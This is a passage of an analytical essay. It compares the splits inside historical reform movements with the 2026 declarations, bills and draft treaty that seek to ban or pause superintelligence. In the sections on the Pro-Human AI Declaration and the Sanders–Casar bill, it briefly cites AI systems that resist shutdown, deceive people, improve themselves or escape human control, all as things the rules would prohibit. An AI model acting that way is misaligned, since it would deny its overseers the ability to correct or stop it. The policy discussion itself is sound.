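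According to Huzzey's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013), apprentices still faced forced labour and physical punishment, but both main parties regarded the terms of 1833 as a solemn bargain with the planters. Buxton did not want to push a weak government too hard. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker from Birmingham, went to the West Indies to collect evidence without the London society's involvement. He published the story of James Williams, an 18-year-old apprentice who said that people were punished more than they had been as slaves. Sturge's allies also started a newspaper, the *British Emancipator* (British Newspaper Archive), in which they wrote that slavery "has not been abolished" and had only changed its name.

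In March 1838 the Commons refused to end apprenticeship early, by 269 votes to 205 according to The Spectator's *Postscript*. One member objected that early freedom would break the contract with the planters by taking away part of their compensation. In May, with few members present, the House voted 96 to 93 to end it early, but the government soon had the vote reversed. Still, the colonial assemblies expected apprenticeship to end soon anyway, and some officials feared a revolt. The assemblies ended it themselves on 1 August 1838.

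By then many abolitionists agreed again. *All England in a Flame*, a report from that April in the American newspaper The Liberator, says Buxton and two other veteran campaigners had finally given up gradual emancipation. Sturge's evidence and a clear target for legislation had done more to reunite them than any discussion of principle.

British abolitionists soon lost that target. Huzzey writes that their different beliefs had been "easily elided and allied" while they could all demand an act of Parliament against the slave trade or slavery in the colonies. After 1838 Sturge's group turned to slavery abroad, while Buxton wanted to promote Christianity and farming by free workers in Africa, and each founded a society. Buxton's society failed after a disastrous expedition up the Niger in 1841. A successor to Sturge's still exists.

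### The American split of 1840

The American Anti-Slavery Society had demanded immediate emancipation since its founding in 1833. Its members already agreed on whether emancipation should be immediate or gradual, the question that had troubled the British, but the society still split in two.

William Lloyd Garrison, who edited *The Liberator*, wanted to end slavery by changing people's consciences and opposed founding a political party. Other members of the American Anti-Slavery Society thought years of petitions had achieved too little. They met in Albany on 1 April 1840 and founded the country's first antislavery party, according to *Liberty Party*, from the Papers of Abraham Lincoln. Six weeks later, the society's annual meeting elected a woman, Abby Kelley, to its business committee by 557 votes to 451, and her opponents walked out.

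They formed a rival society in the basement of the same building, under Lewis Tappan, a New York merchant. Smith, in *The Liberty Party*, puts their number at more than 450, while Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement* gives about 300. The higher figure may count everyone who voted against Kelley. The University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement* notes that no single organisation could speak for abolitionism afterwards.

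Hostility from outside did not keep the abolitionists together. Garrison wrote that week, in a letter quoted in *Anti-Garrison mobocracy, and color prejudice* (Reading Garrison's Letters), that people enraged at seeing black and white abolitionists mix as equals had driven his delegation out of the halls it had hired. Wiebke Marie Junk found that diverse coalitions do well on contested issues, but there are evidently exceptions.

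### Stopping slavery from spreading

The new Liberty Party won about 7,000 votes in 1840 and 62,000 in 1844, when its share was a little over 2% of the total. Its members then found a demand that many more people could support, a ban on slavery in any land that the United States took from Mexico. David Wilmot, a Democratic congressman, proposed the ban in 1846. He said openly that he had no particular sympathy for the slaves and wanted the land for white workers.

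In 1848 most of the Liberty Party joined antislavery Whigs and Democrats to form the Free Soil Party, which opposed any extension of slavery. Its candidate was Martin Van Buren, who as president had promised to veto any bill abolishing slavery in Washington if the slave states objected. He won about 291,000 votes, or 10% of the total, nearly five times the Liberty Party's best result. Some abolitionists refused to join and kept a small party of their own.

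The Republican Party, founded in 1854, adopted the demand, which, like the Statement, left the final outcome open. Salmon Chase, a former Liberty Party member, expected slavery to die once free states surrounded it, and Abraham Lincoln hoped that containment would lead to its "ultimate extinction". Other Republicans would have let it survive in the South forever. They could all vote for the same platform, which promised to leave slavery alone in the states that had it.

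Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with just under 40% of the vote. As Southern states left the Union, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred Congress from ever interfering with slavery in the states. Some of the abolitionists' Republican allies voted for it, though it would have given up what the abolitionists wanted most, and Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he did not object. Too few states ratified the amendment before war made it pointless.

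The coalition achieved its stated aim in June 1862, when Congress banned slavery in the territories. It never had to decide in peacetime what should happen in the South, because the war settled the question. Enslaved people fled to the Union army, some 180,000 black men served in it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865. Without secession, the Republicans might have governed for years while their members disagreed about whether containment was a first step toward abolition or the most they should seek.

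Opposing slavery's extension had also left the rights of freed people undecided. In May 1865 Garrison proposed closing the American Anti-Slavery Society, arguing that its work was done. The members refused by 118 votes to 48, and Wendell Phillips took over to campaign for black men's right to vote. In 1869 women's suffrage campaigners, many of them former abolitionists, split over the Fifteenth Amendment, which banned denying the vote because of race but not because of sex. Lucy Stone accepted it as progress, while Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed it. The two sides ran rival organisations until 1890.

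### Reforms that lead further

Stone and Stanton disagreed about whether a partial measure would bring the rest closer. The French social theorist André Gorz proposed a way to judge this in *Strategy for Labor*, first published in 1964. He called a reform "reformist" if it is limited to what the existing system can easily absorb. A "non-reformist" reform is based on what people need, and changes who holds power so that they can win more later. A pay rise might be reformist, while giving workers control over how their factory runs would be non-reformist if it lasted.

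Prison abolitionists use Gorz's distinction to decide which reforms to support. Critical Resistance, an American group, asks whether a proposed change to policing would reduce the police's budget, equipment and reach. Body cameras fail this test because they add equipment and cost money, while closing a jail passes if nobody builds a replacement.

The distinction caused a public quarrel in June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Campaign Zero, a reform group, proposed eight limits on police use of force, including a ban on chokeholds. Within days abolitionists published eight demands of their own, beginning with defunding the police. Neither list would have attracted much attention before the murder. Campaign Zero apologised for distracting from the abolitionists' work.

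Gorz's test is hard to apply in advance, because people who disagree about the goal will predict different effects of the same measure. Heyrick thought milder slavery would make the British more comfortable with slavery, and Buxton thought it would prepare the way for freedom. A ban on superintelligence that came with funding for research into safe designs would raise the same difficulty. Someone who wanted a permanent ban could call the research a reformist trap, while Yoshua Bengio would probably see it as the purpose of the ban.

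### Bigger cages and partial bans

The legal scholar Gary Francione applies Heyrick's argument to animals. In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), he writes that people have no right to use animals as property, and that welfare reforms mostly make consumers feel better about using them. He would accept a partial measure only if it prohibited some practice outright and did not replace it with a kinder form of exploitation. He would therefore reject a rule that gives hens larger cages. Francione prefers to persuade people to become vegans.

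Defenders of welfare reform answer that hens are suffering now and that better treatment may lead people to take animals more seriously. Sentience Institute, which studies British antislavery for lessons about ending animal farming, treats reforms as useful in some circumstances and tries to identify what those circumstances are.

The dispute became practical in 2011, when the Humane Society of the United States agreed with the main egg producers' association to seek a federal law that would have roughly doubled the space for each caged hen. The Humane Farming Association, another animal protection group, fought the bill because it would have written cages into federal law and overridden stronger state rules. Beef and pork producers also fought it, fearing they would be regulated next, and it never passed. By 2024, about 40% of American laying hens were on cage-free farms, up from 12% in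 2016, mostly because of state laws and promises that campaigners had won from food companies. This is good evidence that reforms can change how farmers keep hens, but it gives little indication of whether they bring the end of egg farming closer.

The American anti-abortion movement had a much larger shared target in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which prevented states from banning most abortions. For nearly 50 years, people who wanted a few limits and people who wanted a total ban could all work to overturn it. Mainstream groups such as National Right to Life supported incremental restrictions, such as waiting periods, parental consent requirements and limits on particular procedures.

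Divisions in the anti-abortion movement appeared after a partial success. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of late abortion. Colorado Right to Life attacked other leaders for celebrating the ruling, because doctors could still use a different method, and the national organisation expelled it. A few years later some activists began to call themselves abolitionists, after Garrison. They want the law to treat abortion as homicide from fertilisation, with no exceptions for rape and with possible prosecution of the woman. Most older groups regard the woman as a second victim. In 2021 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest American Protestant denomination, resolved not to embrace an incremental approach "alone", a word that allowed incrementalists to vote for the resolution.

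The worst clash came in May 2022, days after somebody leaked a draft of *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court ruling that overturned *Roe* that June. A committee of the Louisiana House approved a bill that would have let prosecutors charge women who had abortions with homicide. More than 70 anti-abortion organisations signed an open letter against such laws, and the full House removed the provision by 65 votes to 26. Abolitionists have since had similar bills introduced in several states, but none had passed by the end of 2025. Incrementalists also disagree among themselves about whether Congress should set a national limit or leave the question to the states.

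Until *Dobbs* overturned *Roe*, a state legislator could support a total abortion ban without saying who would go to prison, because courts would strike it down anyway. Signatories of the Statement are now in a similar position and can ask for a ban without saying what a company would have to do to break it.

### Whether a radical wing helps a moderate one

A movement may still gain from having a radical wing. For *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines collected income figures for seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and looked at money from outside supporters, such as foundations, companies and the government. The moderates' income rose sharply when riots and calls for Black Power began, above all for the National Urban League, one of the most cautious groups. This suggests that radicals did not frighten donors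 away from the whole movement, although outside money for CORE and SNCC, the two organisations that became most radical, dried up.

Haines concluded that donors had moved towards moderates because the radicals alarmed them. That is plausible, but Congress also passed major civil rights laws in those years and foundations became more interested in poverty, so some of the money might have come anyway.

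Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's demands and tactics separately. When it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

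Someone who wants superintelligence banned forever has a more radical demand than Bengio but may pursue it just as politely. The experiments give no reason to think that such a person makes Bengio more popular. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a short text, and could not show whether a government would respond.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied the question outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people who had heard more about the protest. Violence seems to have a different effect. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that an armed wing alongside them did not reliably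 help them succeed and tended to reduce participation.

None of these studies covered a movement whose radicals and moderates had signed the same text. Donors could easily tell the Urban League from SNCC. A politician who wanted to reward only the Statement's moderate signatories would first have to identify them.

### When the splits came

| Dispute | What had just happened | What people disagreed about |
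|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1832 | Emancipation looked close | Tactics and control |
| Britain, 1833–38 | Parliament passed a partial law | Apprenticeship and compensation |
| Britain, after 1838 | Victory | What to do next |
| United States, 1840 | Years of little progress | Women's role and elections |
| United States, 1865–69 | Victory, then a new amendment | Whether to stop, and who should vote |
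| Hens, 2011–12 | A draft federal law | Whether to accept larger cages |
| Abortion, 2007 | The Court upheld a partial ban | Whether it was worth celebrating |
| Policing, 2020 | A surge of public support | Limits on force or smaller police forces |
| Abortion, 2022 | Victory was weeks away | Whether to prosecute women |

Only the American split of 1840 clearly followed a long lack of success. The others came after a partial or complete victory, or when one seemed possible, and most of them involved a particular law or list of proposals. Partial success gives people something to accept or refuse, and a draft law has to say who will be punished, who will pay and when the measure starts. But these are a few well-known cases, and quarrels over laws leave better records than local branches that gave up and stopped meeting.

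Some coalitions did not split over partial measures. The campaign against the slave trade united people with different hopes for 20 years and won without an open break over emancipation. The coalition against extending slavery survived three lost presidential elections, a victory and the drafting of the law of 1862. Its demand was precise, and Southern leaders treated even containment as a mortal threat, which gave lukewarm members little reason to compromise. The nuclear freeze campaigners, by contrast, quarrelled after a defeat in the Senate.

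Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would therefore be most likely to split when a legislature starts drafting one. A bill would have to say which research stays legal and whether the ban ends automatically, long before anyone claimed to have met the Statement's conditions. Supporters could still win after a split, as British abolitionists did. Parliament voted to abolish slavery 14 months after the Agency Committee separated from the Anti-Slavery Society.

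## How the wording changed in the declarations and bills of 2026

Three American texts of 2026 repeated the demand for a ban on superintelligence or borrowed its wording, but they differed on whether and how the halt would end. In March, a declaration replaced the Statement's "not lifted before" with "until". Later that month, a Senate bill quoted the Statement and proposed a halt to data centre construction that only another law could end. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a permanent ban on superintelligence. People who want tighter limits on AI have since disagreed openly about Congress, China and how far a law should go, but have disagreed very little about whether a ban should ever end.

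### Two changed phrases in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a list of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute and its allies published on 4 March. The coalition wrote it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", the declaration asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence "until" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it "can be done safely and controllably".

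The 2025 Statement uses the phrases "not lifted before" and "will be done", and the 2026 texts changed both. Both changes favour people who want the ban to end, since "until", which replaced "not lifted before", sounds like a promise to lift the ban.

"Can" makes the scientific condition easier to meet. Suppose again that researchers are 95% sure of a design but only 77% sure that laboratories will follow it and keep it out of the wrong hands. If consensus meant 90% confidence, they would have met the Declaration's condition but not the Statement's. Let τ′ be the first moment at which the Declaration's two conditions hold, and τ the first moment at which the Statement's do. Anyone who believes that superintelligence will be built safely must also believe that it can be, so:

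τ′ ≤ τ

The Statement requires the ban to last at least until τ, and the Declaration suggests that it should end at τ′. Between those two moments, the Declaration would suggest lifting a ban that the Statement still requires. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Susan Rice, Tristan Harris, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim have all endorsed both texts. They could avoid the conflict by following the stricter one.

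The drafters may not have meant anything by either change. The appeal that Paolo Benanti coordinated in September 2025 already contained "until", and Des Browne had used "can" when paraphrasing the Statement. People seem to use these words when they restate the demand from memory.

Several of the Declaration's other principles have no end date, including those that bar AI from legal personhood and forbid developers to design systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. These rules would still apply to a superintelligence that scientists and the public had accepted. A supporter of a permanent ban could therefore endorse the Declaration and argue later that no real superintelligence could obey all 33 principles.

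The coalition also polled 1,004 likely voters. According to results published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed with the superintelligence principle and 9% disagreed. The principle against self-replicating and self-improving systems, which has no condition for ending it, had 76% support. The two principles cover different things, so the gap proves little, but the lack of such a condition evidently didn't deter many voters.

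### Who endorsed it

The religious organisations Hardin names are Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The labour organisations are the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Conservative endorsers include the Institute for Family Studies, Bannon and Beck. Progressive endorsers include Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America and the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader.

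By 5 December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The individuals included Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, whereas none of the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2025 Statement.

Unions had not been prominent in the 2025 coalition. The text they later joined also covers jobs, children, privacy and monopolies, and many of them may have cared more about those subjects than about superintelligence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement, which supports the "spirit" of the principles and lists eight policies, from collective bargaining to copyright, but doesn't mention superintelligence.

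In the Future of Life Institute's version of the text, all signatories "agree with the spirit of" the 33 principles, so an endorsement is weak evidence that a signatory accepts any particular word in them. Moore called superintelligence immoral in 2025 and in 2026 endorsed the principles, one of which uses the word "until", but he may not have changed his mind.

### A data centre bill that quotes the Statement

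Three weeks after the Declaration, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to stop anyone building or upgrading AI data centres. The draft text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), opens with findings that quote the Statement's sentence and attribute it to Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders". The bill presents it as one of several calls for "regulation and reasonable pauses". The word "pauses" implies that the ban would be temporary, an interpretation Stephen Fry might not share.

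The halt on construction could end only after Congress had passed one or more laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before companies release them
- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates
- protect the neighbours of new data centres, by keeping their electricity bills down and letting them reject a project, among other things

One of those laws would also have to contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes another version, even closer to the Statement's phrase, under which the moratorium "shall not be lifted until" Congress passes such a law.

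Under the termination clause, protections for workers and neighbours are necessary but not sufficient to end the halt, and construction can't resume until Congress says so. Without the clause, a company could argue in court that existing laws already provided those protections and that the halt was therefore over. The Statement leaves open whether meeting its conditions would be enough to lift its prohibition, but supporters of a permanent ban read those conditions in much the same way, as necessary but not sufficient.

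Unlike the American restriction on edited embryos, which Congress must renew each year, the halt on data centres would continue if Congress did nothing. A later Congress could still repeal the act. The bill would restrict data centres without banning superintelligence, so a company with enough computing power in its existing buildings could carry on training models.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

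On 3 September Sanders announced a second bill with Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Its two main parts would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI, according to the press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, though Representative Don Beyer had signed the Statement nearly a year earlier.

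The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

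The pause could therefore end without scientific consensus or public buy-in. A president who wanted to end it could fill the posts quickly and issue rules within months, though the Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

Both the permanent ban on superintelligence and the data centre "moratorium" would take an act of Congress to end. The data centre bill lists requirements, so a company could make its case for ending the moratorium by arguing that Congress had met them. The permanent ban would have no such list and no clause for ending it, so a company that wanted to build superintelligence in 2045 would have to persuade Congress that the ban had been a mistake or was out of date.

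Sanders and Casar mostly argued for a permanent ban for reasons that could stop applying. In the press release, Sanders wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control" and Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful to control". On X, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". If uncontrollability is part of the definition, the ban would not cover a superintelligence that people could control. Bengio could support a permanent ban of that kind without changing his position.

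### What the bill would count as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need only meet one. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A perfectly obedient system could meet either definition.

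"Match" is a far lower threshold than the Statement's "significantly outperform". On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, a permanent ban based on the summary's definition might have covered a product already on sale.

The bill introduced three weeks later has a narrower first definition, which Stan describes as covering any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. This is still much broader than the Statement's definition and closer to the looser one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 press release. A signatory who wanted the ban to end one day might therefore object that the bill's ban would last longer and cover more than they wanted.

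The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, it lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive people, and help design biological weapons. Sanders and Casar had said in September that existing models could already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the bill would outlaw some of today's systems.

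That makes the permanent part of the bill broader than its title suggests. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing them. But it isn't clear how anyone would remove the ability to speed up AI research from a model that is good at programming.

### Penalties and prospects

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning that the government would dissolve it. Criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

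The bill has little chance of passing in this Congress, which Republicans control. The week it was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that whoever won superintelligence would win. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson was open to some rules but had ruled out a moratorium a week earlier. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after early January 2027.

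Casar has since concentrated on a narrower proposal. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. A day earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would bar companies from letting self-improvement continue unchecked "until we have better control", according to Reason. He thought it might win some Republican support.

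Within two months, Casar went from proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence to proposing a conditional ban on self-improvement. He hasn't abandoned the first bill, and he pointed to it when the interviewer asked how the narrower ban would work. The Declaration does the reverse, using "until" for superintelligence but setting no end to its rule against autonomous self-improvement. If either group had thought hard about which technology deserved a permanent ban, they would probably have noticed the difference. More likely, Casar and the Declaration's drafters were thinking about what to stop now and used the first phrase that occurred to them.

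### A treaty against "premature" superintelligence

MIRI, Nate Soares's organisation, worded its draft treaty more deliberately. The treaty is meant to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies that there could be a right time. It would hold superintelligence back until people had developed and implemented proper safeguards.

The treaty's word "implemented" is closer to the Statement's "will be done" than to the Declaration's "can be done", because a safe design on paper would not be enough. The treaty would not make public buy-in a separate condition. Its council would judge when to relax the restrictions, and citizens would have a say only through their governments. This fits Soares's objection to a public veto.

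In the short term, the treaty is stricter than the Sanders and Casar bill. Its limit on training runs is a tenth of the level at which the bill's pause begins, so a model like DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal under the treaty but too small for the pause to cover. In the long term, the bill is stricter, because the treaty's restrictions are supposed to end.

The bill and the treaty could conflict. Suppose the United States passed the bill and also joined the treaty, and in 2050 the council decided that the safeguards were good enough. Chinese laboratories could then go ahead, but American ones could not legally do so until Congress repealed the law. Supporters of a permanent ban would have to defend it in Washington while a rival country was building what it prohibits.

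| Text | What it would stop | How that could end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Not before consensus and buy-in | Nobody named |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | When proper safeguards are in place | A council of member states |
| The Declaration, 2026 | Superintelligence | "Until" consensus and buy-in | Nobody named |
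| Data centre bill | New and upgraded data centres | A law that sets protections and expressly ends the halt | Congress |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence and its "precursors" | Repeal | Congress |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations | When the department has staff and rules | The department |
| Casar's proposed smaller bill | Recursive self-improvement | "Until we have better control" | Not yet specified |

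### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, between the announcement of the permanent ban and its introduction, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, had asked for a ban "until" certain conditions were met, while Sanders wanted a permanent one, but nobody seems to have treated this difference as a problem.

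Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk", and both men attacked the power of AI billionaires. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, but Bannon preferred executive action by Trump because he expected legislation on such a complicated technology to "take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). He was probably right about Congress, but the day before, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules.

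This disagreement affects how long a ban would last, although neither man appears to have raised the point. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on taking office, while a law stays in force until Congress changes it. Bannon's ban by executive order would therefore be much easier to undo than Sanders's ban by law, even if the order were worded as permanent and the law as temporary.

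Sanders and Bannon disagreed more about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, with no American chips for China, before turning to rules at home. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took this as a sign of the limits of their alliance. The difference is serious for anyone who wants a worldwide ban, because China is unlikely to accept inspections from a country that is trying to cut it off.

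### How people responded to "permanent"

The bill's first named supporters included employees of the companies it would restrict. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That reasoning would justify a temporary ban, but Scholz was evidently willing to back a permanent one, perhaps because the two are identical for as long as anyone can foresee.

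The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He could have meant the ban's permanence, the breadth of the definitions, the prison terms or the new department. He had earlier called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, so he may have been most concerned about acting without China. Casar said others, some of them in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

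Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). His objection would apply equally to a ten-year ban.

Gary Marcus, a writer and AI researcher who could accept a long pause, is the clearest example of someone who gave permanence as a reason for objecting. Dean Ball said he would have stayed silent about a plain "never", but the bill is a poor test of that remark because it also includes federal charters, a form of licensing, which is what Ball fears most.

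Roll Call's report on the bill doesn't quote any of the well-known signatories who want the ban to be temporary, such as Bengio, Soares or Max Tegmark. This is weak evidence of what they think. They could support the bill without contradicting the Statement, or they could dislike that its ban is permanent but see no point in arguing over a bill that Congress won't pass.

The visible disagreements are therefore about who should act, whether to wait for China, and how much AI a law should cover. British abolitionists and American arms controllers similarly argued about methods and partial measures long before anyone had to settle the final goal. Under Casar's smaller bill, the question of whether to end a ban could arise sooner. If Congress banned self-improving AI "until we have better control", a laboratory could claim within a year or two that it had better control, and the ban's supporters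 would have to decide whether to believe it.
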